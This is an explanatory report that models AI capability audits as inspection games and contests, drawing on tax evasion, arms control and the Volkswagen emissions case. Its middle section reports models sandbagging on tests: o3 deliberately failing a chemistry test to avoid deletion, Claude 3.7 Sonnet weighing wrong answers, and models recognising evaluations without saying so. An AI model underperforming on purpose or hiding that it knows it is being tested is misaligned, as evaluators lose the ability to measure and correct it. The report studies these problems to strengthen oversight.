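# Auditing and Concealment Between AI Developers and External Evaluators

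## Who hides what from whom, and why would either side pay for it?

In an AI audit, someone outside the company that built an AI model checks both the model and the company. Audits are needed because a company knows far more about its own model than outsiders do, and because some abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws in software, bring expensive duties. A company that discovers such an ability can report it or try to hide it. An outside body that suspects hiding can search harder. Hiding and searching both take money, staff and computing power, and the value of each depends on how much the other side does. Economists see the same structure in tax collection and law enforcement.

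### The parties

The developer is the company that builds a model and reports on its capabilities, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most important report here is the clean report, in which a developer states that its model has no capability above the relevant threshold.

The evaluator is an outside body, governmental or private, that checks the developer's report. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes a letter in which the director of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the institute tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, lists both AISI and Apollo Research, a private organization, as external evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for a profession of such auditors with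 secure access to non-public information. They observe that most outside assessments today rely on public information. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

A public authority may stand behind the evaluator, with the power to attach consequences to a finding. In car emissions testing, a regulator must certify a car before anyone may sell it. Public authorities have less power over AI developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Models of auditing often treat the evaluator and the authority as one player, but their motives can differ. An institute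 that exposes a hidden capability gains standing and fulfils its mandate, while the authority benefits from the harm prevented, and these gains need not be equal.

### Silence, selection, concealment and sandbagging

An evaluator can end up with too low an estimate of a model in four ways, and people often run them together.

A developer may have a capable model and say nothing about it. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff worries about such models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which retells that account, adds that the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. This silence keeps the public ignorant, but it involves no false statement, and nothing in either account indicates that the companies misled an evaluator.

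Selective reporting means publishing only the true results that look good. A developer might publish the score from a weak test set-up and leave out the score from a strong one. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings.

Concealment is a costly action the developer takes to make an existing capability harder to find, such as training the model to fail on the kinds of question that evaluators are known to ask. For an economist, the cost sets concealment apart because the developer must decide how much to spend on it.

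Sandbagging means that a model scores below its true ability on a test, whatever the cause. A developer may have trained the model to do this to conceal its ability, or the model may do it without anyone at the company wanting it to. Anthropic's 2026 risk report allows that models could underperform on dangerous-capability tests either because humans instruct them to or by their own choice, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

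An evaluator who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the developer is concealing something or the model is sandbagging on its own. The two call for different remedies, because a fine can deter a developer from concealing but has no deterrent effect when the developer does not know about the sandbagging. In that case, the developer is also being deceived and has good reason to help the evaluator. The economic theory of auditing is about the developer's choices, so it applies to a model's own sandbagging only indirectly, as noise in the test.

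### Reasons to hide and reasons to disclose

According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds, which the companies judge partly by testing. If a model tests below the threshold, the developer can release it as planned. If it tests above, the developer pays for extra safeguards, waits while its staff build them and competitors go ahead, and then sells a product that refuses more requests. The gain from hiding, written $G$, is everything the developer saves by not disclosing, before subtracting the cost of concealment and any penalties.

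Trade secrets give even honest developers a reason to withhold information. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, but they want auditors to see model internals, training processes and the allocation of computing power, all of which a rival would like to know. A developer with nothing to hide may therefore refuse the same request as one with a great deal to hide, so an evaluator learns little from the refusal alone.

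However, developers sell their models' abilities. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters that the model could do anything a human can do with a computer. Customers and investors reward such claims, which can tempt developers to overstate what their models can do. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions smartphone makers who gamed a common benchmark with software that raised performance when it detected the test.

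Investors, customers and insurers also want to know whether the promised safeguards exist, and Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to make them more willing to invest and buy. A developer with a reputation for candour benefits more from a clean report, because more people believe it. A false clean report adds legal risk, because it can turn a safety problem into a case of fraud. The stakes are $V_d$, the developer's loss when an evaluator finds a hidden capability, and $V_a$, the evaluator's gain from the same discovery.

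These motives conflict because a developer cannot easily tell customers that its model is excellent at a task and tell the evaluator that it is poor at it, when the evaluator can read the advertisements. Developers are therefore probably most tempted to hide a capability when it has few paying customers or when the model is not on sale at all. This is an inference from the incentives, and nobody has measured it.

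### A disclosure: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows both sets of motives. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

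On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that test material might have leaked into the training data, so they assembled 20 newer flaws in the V8 browser engine. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

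The designation led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, restrict the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and warn that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that when customers use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, a flagged task stops even if it has nothing to do with security. No outside body required the label. The threshold is in the Preparedness Framework, which is an internal policy, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the tests and drew the conclusion. It said it made the August announcement because it thought transparency was important.

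So a developer disclosed even though silence might have saved it time, but it is unclear how far this generalises. The announcement also advertised the model to people who defend networks and want a model that finds flaws. It came only weeks after other OpenAI models, under test, had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, when being caught hiding a cyber capability would have been especially damaging. And because successful concealment stays out of public view, counting announcements cannot show how common it is among developers.

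### A concealment: Volkswagen

Volkswagen designed diesel cars to hide their true emissions from regulators, and it admitted the facts in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. Stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, applied in full from model year 2007. Around 2006, supervisors in engine development realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using driving patterns they had published. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised those patterns and ran the car in a mode that met the limits. On the road the car switched to another mode, in which it sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Lower-level engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. In November a supervisor listened to their objections, decided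 to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

The agreement also shows what the company gained. In cars with the larger three-litre engine, engineers at its subsidiary Audi reduced the injection of a urea solution that cleans the exhaust whenever the car was not being tested. The car could then use a smaller tank for the solution, which left more room for luggage, and could go longer between services. Audi thought that both helped sales. In this case, $G$ was a more attractive car and not having to solve the engineering problem.

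Volkswagen had to keep working for years to hide its deception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes the later history. Around 2012, parts began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. By 2014, they had refined the software so that cars started in road mode and also used the angle of the steering wheel to detect a test. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars as an update and told regulators that it improved durability and emissions.

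Road tests exposed the scheme. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements taken on the road, which disagreed sharply with the laboratory figures. More runs of the official test would never have exposed the scheme, because the software was designed to pass it. California's regulator, working with the federal one, then asked increasingly specific questions and tested cars itself, while Volkswagen employees offered innocent technical explanations for over 18 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* records that the company pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017. It had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States. The criminal fine and accompanying civil penalties came to $4.3 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion.

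Losses on that scale did not deter the supervisors in 2006. They may not have foreseen how large the losses would be, or they may have thought discovery so unlikely that the expected loss was modest.

The parallel with AI has limits. American law already defined and banned the "defeat device", and no car could go on sale without a certificate, whereas OpenAI set its own threshold. A car's software also does what engineers wrote it to do, while a low score from an AI model has more possible causes.

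### How much of this happens in AI?

There is very little evidence that AI developers deliberately hide dangerous capabilities. Kovařík and colleagues collect cases in which people used software to mislead a tester. Besides the diesel cars and the smartphones, they include HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them months later, after an update. None of their cases involves an AI developer hiding what a leading model can do. Brundage and colleagues treat withheld findings as something outsiders cannot rule out, but report no instance of a hidden capability. Neither work is a systematic search, and good concealment leaves no public trace. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of developers with a dangerous capability hide it (the hiding rate).

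There is better evidence of models underperforming without such a plan, though mostly from artificial settings. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing score, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Kovařík and colleagues show that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a biology test with a similar threat, considered in its written reasoning giving wrong answers but then gave the right ones.

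A model that recognises a test can sandbag on it, and models are getting better at recognising tests. O'Brien reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, against 72 percent for its predecessor, and disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. These figures show an opportunity to sandbag but don't measure how often models do it.

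The effect does not require reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. To keep out fast copiers, the experimenters checked copying rates in particular test episodes. The population evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else.

### The vocabulary of games

Ordinary statistics mislead when a system changes its behaviour because it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined AI coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Suppose a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1 percent of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so a perfect record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.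 Now suppose instead that it recognises every test and writes secure code in all of them. It is then certain to pass, as a well-behaved assistant would be, so the odds are still even after 1,000 passes. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, deals with such situations.

In a small example with invented figures, a firm must keep an incriminating file in one of two rooms, and an inspector has time to search only one. An inspector who searches the right room always finds the file if the room is tidy, but only half the time if it is cluttered. If the inspector finds the file, the firm loses 90 and the inspector gains 90; otherwise both get nothing.

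If the firm always used the cluttered room, the inspector would always search there. The firm would then do better to move the file to the tidy room, the inspector would follow, and the cycle would repeat. The two sides can reach a stable outcome if each chooses a room at random with the right probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. Let $y$ be the probability that the inspector searches the tidy room. The inspector then finds a file in the tidy room with probability $y$ and a file in the cluttered room with probability $(1-y)/2$. These probabilities are equal at $y = 1/3$, so the firm then has no reason to prefer either room. By the same reasoning from the inspector's side, the firm uses the tidy room one third of the time.

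The inspector then finds the file with probability 1/3. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so the firm's is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-90) = -30$ and the inspector's is 30. The two strategies form an equilibrium because neither side can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

The firm in this example would pay up to 15 for clutter. With two tidy rooms, the inspector would find the file half the time, and the firm's expected loss would be 45. Clutter reduces that loss by 15. If the inspector still chose rooms by coin toss, the firm would always hide the file in the clutter, which would cut its expected loss to 22.5 and save it 22.5. The inspector's reaction to the clutter reduces that saving by a third, to 15.

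In an AI audit, a developer may be hiding a capability or may have none to hide. Let $\lambda$ be the share of developers that have the capability. The evaluator doesn't know which developers these are and sees only which ones submit a clean report, meaning a report that they don't have it. If $\lambda$ is one half and every developer with the capability hides it, half of all clean reports are false. If none of them hide it, all clean reports are true. A mixed strategy can describe a population in which some developers with the capability hide it and others disclose it, so individual companies need not choose at random.

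This raises three questions, none with an obvious answer. The first is whether cheaper concealment raises or lowers the total that developers and evaluators spend. Developers might buy more of it and evaluators might spend more in response, as virus writers and antivirus companies do, or evaluators might decide that searching is no longer worth the money. The second is when that spending is wasted, since an audit that finds nothing may still have kept a developer honest. The third is how the answers change with the evaluator's access to the model and skill at finding what is hidden.

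## What does a game with only "hide" and "inspect" predict?

In the simplest model of this conflict, each side makes one decision. A developer that has a dangerous capability either hides it or discloses it, and the evaluator either inspects or does not. Game theorists call this an inspection game and first studied it for arms control in the early 1960s.

### Origins in arms control

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should use a small number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of events, such as tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works through a case with two periods and one inspection. The violator can see whether the inspector has come. The violator's payoff is 1 for a successful violation and −1 for a detected one.

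The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the inspection for later. A violator who acts at once succeeds two times in three, for an expected gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A violator who waits can break the rules safely if the inspection has been used, which happens one time in three, so the expected gain is also 1/3. The inspector saves the inspection more often than not because an unused inspection still deters violations.

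In Dresher's version, whatever one side lost the other gained. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that assumption, because a detected violation can be bad for both sides when the inspector wants the treaty kept. He also made an important change by letting the inspector announce a plan in advance. By the time Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, researchers had also applied such models to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

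### Solving the game

Suppose that an inspection reduces the evaluator's payoff by $k$ and finds a hidden capability with probability $d$. The evaluator decides whether to inspect before it knows what the developer has done. Let $\beta$ be the inspection rate, the probability that the evaluator inspects, and let $\alpha$ be the hiding rate. For now, every developer has the capability.

A developer that discloses gets 0. A developer that hides gains $G$ and loses $V_d$ if the evaluator finds the capability, which happens with probability $\beta d$. Its expected payoff from hiding is therefore

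$$G - \beta d V_d .$$

If this is positive, every developer hides. The evaluator then has plenty to find and inspects more. If it is negative, nobody hides, so inspections find nothing and the evaluator stops paying for them. The situation is stable only when the payoff is exactly zero, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{G}{d\,V_d}.$$

The evaluator's sum is similar. An inspection costs $k$ and yields $V_a$ if the developer is hiding something and the inspection finds it, so its expected payoff is $\alpha d V_a - k$. This is zero when

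$$\alpha = \frac{k}{d\,V_a}.$$

With $G = 64$, $V_d = V_a = 100$, $k = 20$ and $d = 0.8$, the evaluator inspects 64/80 = 80% of developers, and 20/80 = 25% of developers hide. Audit spending averages $0.8 \times 20 = 16$ per developer.

These formulas hold only when $G$ is smaller than $dV_d$ and $k$ is smaller than $dV_a$. If the gain from hiding were 90, developers would hide even when they knew an inspection was coming. If an inspection cost 90, the evaluator would never inspect, and every developer would hide.

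Both sides play mixed strategies, as in the example of the two rooms. The developer's gain and loss therefore determine how often the evaluator inspects, and the evaluator's cost and reward determine how often developers hide.

### The paradox of penalties

Suppose a new law doubles the developer's loss from discovery, so that $V_d = 200$. The inspection rate falls to 64/160 = 0.4, but the hiding rate stays at 0.25 because $V_d$ does not appear in its formula. At first, the heavier penalty makes hiding worse for developers than not hiding, so they hide less. The evaluator then finds too little to justify inspecting, and it inspects less until developers again do equally well whether or not they hide.

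The law cuts audit spending from 16 to 8, but the evaluator then finds only 32 percent of hidden capabilities, down from 64 percent. As a result, the share of developers that hide successfully rises from 9 percent to 17 percent.

Tsebelis made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, crime is a bet against a fixed chance of punishment, and a heavier penalty always deters. Tsebelis treated the police as a second player who responds to the amount of crime. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), he reached the same conclusion from two more elaborate models, one where each side is unsure about the other and one where both have more than two options.

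Critics have disputed the assumption that a penalty changes only the offender's payoff. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), which applies the game to tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. In the model of public transport ticket inspection that Avenhaus (2004) solves in *Applications of Inspection Games*, for example, the transport company keeps the fines. The inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves both.

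The same thing happens in an AI audit if the evaluator gains more from a discovery when the developer loses more. If $V_a$ also doubles to 200, the hiding rate falls from 0.25 to 0.125. An evaluator that receives part of the fine would fit this description. An institute on a fixed grant would fit it less well, although it might earn more credit for exposing a bigger scandal.

Avenhaus also compared his model with ticket inspection in Munich. The inspection rate there was close to the model's prediction. The model also predicts that fines just cover the cost of inspecting, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, and that inspectors did not adapt enough to differences in when and how often people travelled.

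Other objections concern the structure of the game. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds Tsebelis's model using findings mainly from British studies and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law. The political scientist William Bianco objected that an offender might make a deal with the inspector, which a game played once between strangers leaves out.

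Real players may also never reach the equilibrium. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a version in which both players are AI models in training. A solver answers questions and may gain from giving a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor decides whether to check. If checks are perfect and false alarms do no harm, their equilibrium has the same form as the one above, and they too observe that heavier penalties weaken the incentive to audit. But the equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, meaning that players who adjust gradually need not settle there. They therefore propose changing the rewards throughout training. With a small coding model, this cut hallucinations (plausible but false answers) by 52 percent compared with their best alternative.

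### What people do in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experiment to test the paradox. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports detailed results from 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it exposed a theft.

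The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 points in the other half. One group started with the small fine and another with the large one, so that Rauhut and Junker could separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice. In theory, the larger fine should have left the theft rate at 50 percent (5/10) and cut the inspection rate from 83 percent (5/6) to 20 percent (5/25). The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 per-round averages in each condition.

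| Fine and order | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Small fine, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Large fine, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Large fine, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

The larger fine reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, contrary to the theory.

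The two departures are related. The large fine deterred thieves because inspectors did not reduce inspections as much as the theory predicts. A thief gains 5 points from stealing. With the small fine, an inspection rate of 64 percent gives an expected fine of only 3.8 points, so stealing was profitable on average. With the large fine, even an inspection rate of 31 percent gives an expected fine of almost 8 points, which is more than the thief gains.

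Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits on human reasoning. In their computer simulations, agents that learned perfectly from experience and calculated without error swung widely above and below the equilibrium, but their average behaviour matched it. When about half of each decision was random, the simulated rates resembled the human ones. Adding random errors only to the agents' estimates of one another did not produce a good match. Rauhut and Junker admit that the results depend on the kind of randomness they chose, so the simulations show only one possible cause of the human behaviour.

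Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Rauhut and Junker cite a large review that found no consistent effect of harsher sentences on crime, along with several studies that did find one. Rauhut (2015) reported further experiments on the inspectors' side in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*.

These results are hard to apply to AI because the participants were individuals playing for small sums. But the experiments do show that the paradox depends on the evaluator inspecting less when it finds less concealment. An institute with a fixed annual budget and a duty to test every leading model may never cut back its inspections, in which case a heavier penalty would simply deter concealment.

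### Adding a price for hiding

Hiding is free in the game so far. Suppose instead that a developer must pay a fixed amount $h$ to conceal its capability, whether or not the evaluator inspects. The calculation below is this report's own extension of the published game.

The payoff from hiding is now $G - h - \beta d V_d$, so the inspection rate becomes $\beta = (G-h)/(dV_d)$. The hiding rate is still $k/(dV_a)$, because $h$ does not affect what the evaluator gains from an inspection. Total spending $W$ is the hiding rate times the cost of hiding, plus the inspection rate times the cost of inspecting:

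$$W = \frac{k h}{d\,V_a} + \frac{k (G-h)}{d\,V_d}.$$

If the cost of hiding falls by 1, each developer that hides saves 1, which lowers average concealment spending by $k/(dV_a)$. Hiding also becomes more tempting, so the evaluator has to inspect more often, which raises audit spending by $k/(dV_d)$. Total spending therefore rises if the stake $V_a$ is larger than the stake $V_d$, and falls if it is smaller.

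| Cost of hiding, $h$ | $W$ with equal stakes ($V_d = V_a = 100$) | $W$ with $V_a = 200$, $V_d = 100$ | $W$ with $V_a = 100$, $V_d = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| 16 | 4 + 12 = 16 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| 0 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

In each sum, the first number is concealment spending and the second is audit spending. With equal stakes, cheaper hiding reduces developers' spending and raises the evaluator's by the same amount, so the total stays at 16. If the evaluator has more at stake, few developers hide, so cheaper hiding saves them little and total spending rises. If the developer has more at stake, a few extra inspections are enough to offset the added temptation to hide, and total spending falls.

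In each of these cases, developers' expected payoff from hiding stays at zero, because the extra inspections cancel the saving from the lower price.

The formula no longer applies when $h$ exceeds $G$. Just below that point, at $h = 63$ with equal stakes, a quarter of developers still hide and total spending is still 16. Just above it, hiding costs more than it could gain, so nobody hides, the evaluator has no reason to inspect, and spending drops to zero. A policy that makes concealment more expensive may therefore save nothing unless it raises $h$ above $G$.

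These results also hold when only some developers have the capability. Let $\lambda$ again be the share that has it, and suppose that the evaluator inspects only developers that submit a clean report. Then $k/(dV_a)$ is the evaluator's suspicion $\mu$, the chance that a clean report is false. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.25$, one third of the developers with the capability hide it. Total spending is the amount in the formula multiplied by $(1-\lambda)/(1-\mu)$, which is 2/3 here. Cheaper hiding still moves the total in the same direction because this factor does not depend on $h$.

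### Announcing the inspection rate

In the game so far, the evaluator cannot commit to a level of audit effort. Commitment would mean fixing that level in advance and carrying it out even when the evaluator expects to find nothing.

Suppose hiding is free, as in the original numbers, and the evaluator announces an inspection rate of 0.81 instead of 0.8. A developer then expects $64 - 0.81 \times 80 = -0.8$ from hiding, so it discloses. The hiding rate drops from 25 percent to zero, while audit spending rises only from 16 to 16.2.

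Von Stengel, building on Maschler, proves a general version of this result. An inspector that can commit chooses the same inspection rate as before, and the inspected party stops breaking the rules even though breaking them would leave it no worse off. If it kept breaking them, the inspector could announce a slightly higher rate and make violations unprofitable. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume the opposite, that people who are indifferent between honesty and lying do whatever is worst for the auditor. The auditor may then have no exact best policy, because any small margin above the threshold works and a smaller one would require less auditing. Under both models, the practical choice is to inspect at slightly above the break-even rate.

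Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. If $V_d$ doubles, the evaluator can announce an inspection rate just above 0.4 and deter all hiding at a cost of about 8 instead of 16. Das and colleagues prove a related result for a broad class of audits, such as checks on whether benefit applicants own more than they claim. They show that when the auditor commits, heavier penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor.

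Under commitment, however, cheaper concealment always raises spending (own calculation). Developers never hide, so they save nothing when concealment costs less, and the evaluator has to inspect more often to keep hiding unprofitable. If $h$ falls from 32 to 0, the break-even inspection rate rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and audit spending rises from 8 to 16, regardless of the evaluator's stakes.

But not every evaluator would want to commit. Von Stengel's result requires that the inspector prefer lawful behaviour to violations, even after counting what it gains by catching them. An evaluator that values only discoveries breaks even without commitment and loses 16.2 with it, because it spends resources on inspections that find nothing. If each act of hiding also does harm worth $H$ to the evaluator, and it still gains $V_a$ from a discovery, it expects to lose $0.25H$ without commitment. Committing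 is then worthwhile when $H$ is above about 65 (own calculation). A public authority that bears the harm may therefore have to require the inspections and pay for them, since an institute that benefits only from discoveries has no interest in committing to them.

The promise also has to be believable. Once every developer discloses, the evaluator can save money by quietly skipping inspections, and developers who expect this will start hiding again. Von Stengel's inspector uses a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds others can verify. A law that requires and funds random audits would have a similar effect.

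False alarms make commitment even more valuable. In Avenhaus's model of a disarmament treaty, the inspector's tests sometimes accuse an innocent state, and the inspector never achieves full compliance if it can choose not to test. The state does comply if the inspector always tests and credibly announces how readily its tests will raise an alarm.

Officials have complained to Avenhaus and his colleagues that these models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified, and an AI developer could make the same complaint about an audit. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is stable requires working out what a party would gain by cheating. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on arms-control inspections, reports that inspected parties do obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. When inspections are costly, only the game with commitment can produce universal compliance.

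### Effort as a choice

The game doesn't let either side vary its effort. An inspection finds a hidden capability with probability 0.8 whether the developer concealed it carelessly or well, and the evaluator can't improve its chances by searching longer. In the Volkswagen case, both sides increased their efforts over time. A heavier penalty could also lead a developer to spend more on concealment, but $h$ is fixed in this game. A model that includes these effects has to let the detection probability depend on how much each side spends.

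## What happens when both sides choose how much to spend?

*A contest with the taxman* (Bayer, 2006) models tax evasion as what economists call a contest, a game in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much both sides spend. A taxpayer who hides income can pay to make it harder to find, and the tax authority can pay to search harder. In the model, higher tax rates cause more evasion and lead both sides to waste more resources on the contest.

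The idea also applies outside tax. *Finding out who the crooks are* (Bayer, 2004) mentions a landlord who accepts a lower rent in exchange for cash, a factory owner who pays someone to dump toxic waste, and an antique dealer who ages the wood of a chair with chemicals. Each makes a false statement that someone else may check, and pays to make it harder to disprove. A developer that trains its model to fail the questions evaluators usually ask does the same.

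### From taxpayers to developers

Bayer and Sutter (2004), in *The excess burden of tax evasion*, describe a simple version of the contest. A taxpayer randomly earns either a fixed income or nothing. The taxpayer then declares either the income or nothing, and an evader also chooses how much effort to put into concealment. The tax authority sees the declaration but not the true income or the concealment effort, and chooses how much effort to put into investigating.

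| In the tax model | In an AI audit | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of taxpayers who earned the income | Share of developers that have the capability | $\lambda$ |
| Share of earners who declare nothing | Hiding rate | $\alpha$ |
| Chance that a declaration of no income is false | Suspicion | $\mu$ |
| Tax saved by evading | Gain from hiding | $G$ |
| Evaded tax plus surcharge, paid if caught | Stakes | $V_d$, $V_a$ |
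| Concealment effort, and its cost per unit | The same | $E$, $c_e$ |
| Detection effort, and its cost per unit | Audit effort | $A$, $c_a$ |
| Chance that the authority can prove the income | Detection probability | $P$ |

In the tax model, the taxpayer pays the authority, so both sides have the same amount at stake. When a developer loses customers after a discovery, the evaluator does not gain them. The formulas below therefore allow the two stakes, $V_d$ and $V_a$, to differ, which goes beyond the published model (own calculation). Both versions leave out false alarms, so a developer that has nothing to hide never fails an audit.

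In the model, the authority cannot commit to an audit plan in advance. Bayer defends this assumption by pointing out that commitment works only if taxpayers know the plan and believe it, and that real tax authorities keep their plans secret. As evidence that taxpayers disbelieve announced audits, Bayer cites a field experiment in Minnesota in which a letter announcing an audit did not significantly change what people reported. Bayer and Sutter describe the same experiment differently, writing that taxpayers with low and middle incomes declared more after the letter and those with high incomes declared less.

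The detection probability is the evaluator's share of the total effort:

$$P = \frac{A}{A+E}.$$

If both sides put in the same effort, the evaluator finds the capability half the time. If the evaluator puts in twice as much effort as the developer, it succeeds two times in three. The evaluator's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so it stays the same if both sides double theirs.

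Researchers use this formula for many kinds of contest, but nobody has tested it on AI audits. It also implies that if the hider makes no effort, even the smallest audit is certain to succeed. In practice, an evaluator who ran only a few tests could easily miss a capability that nobody had concealed. *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025) avoids this problem by using a different formula.

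### How much each side spends

A hiding developer wants to keep the sum of two things low: its expected loss from discovery, $V_d P$, and its spending on concealment, $c_e E$. By calculus, one more unit of concealment lowers $P$ by $A/(A+E)^2$, which is the same as $P(1-P)/E$. The developer keeps buying concealment until the loss it avoids with the next unit equals the price of that unit:

$$V_d\,\frac{P(1-P)}{E} = c_e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_e E = V_d\,P(1-P).$$

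The evaluator makes a similar calculation, but it gains $V_a$ only if the clean report in front of it is false, which has probability $\mu$. One more unit of audit effort raises $P$ by $P(1-P)/A$. The evaluator therefore spends, on each clean report,

$$c_a A = \mu V_a\,P(1-P).$$

Dividing the second result by the first gives the odds of detection, meaning the chance of finding the capability divided by the chance of missing it:

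$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{A}{E} = \frac{\mu\,V_a\,c_e}{V_d\,c_a}.$$

The evaluator's odds are better when it is more suspicious, when it has more to gain, or when concealment takes more resources. They are worse when the developer has more to lose or when auditing takes more resources.

With both stakes at 100, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $G = 64$ as before, let a unit of effort cost each side 1. If every developer with the capability hides it, $\mu = 0.5$. The odds of detection are 1 to 2, which means $P = 1/3$. A hiding developer spends $100 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 22.2$ and the evaluator spends half as much, 11.1, on each clean report. Only half of the developers have anything to conceal, so total spending per developer is

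$$W = 0.5 \times 22.2 + 11.1 = 22.2.$$

Neither side can do better by changing only its own effort. A hider that spends 22.2 has a combined cost of 55.6, which is its spending plus an expected loss of 33.3. If it cut its spending to 15, the chance of discovery would rise to 43 percent and the combined cost to 57.6. If it raised its spending to 30, discovery would become less likely, but the combined cost would rise to 57.0.

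The evaluator spends less than a developer that is hiding something because it can't tell which clean reports are false. Half of its effort goes into searching models with nothing hidden in them, so a search is worth half as much to it as it would be if it knew the developer was hiding something.

If both sides halved their efforts, the evaluator would still find one hidden capability in three, and total spending would fall from 22.2 to 11.1. But each side would then have a reason to raise its effort again. *The excess burden of tax evasion* (Bayer and Sutter, 2009), the journal version of their study, describes a joint reduction as a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

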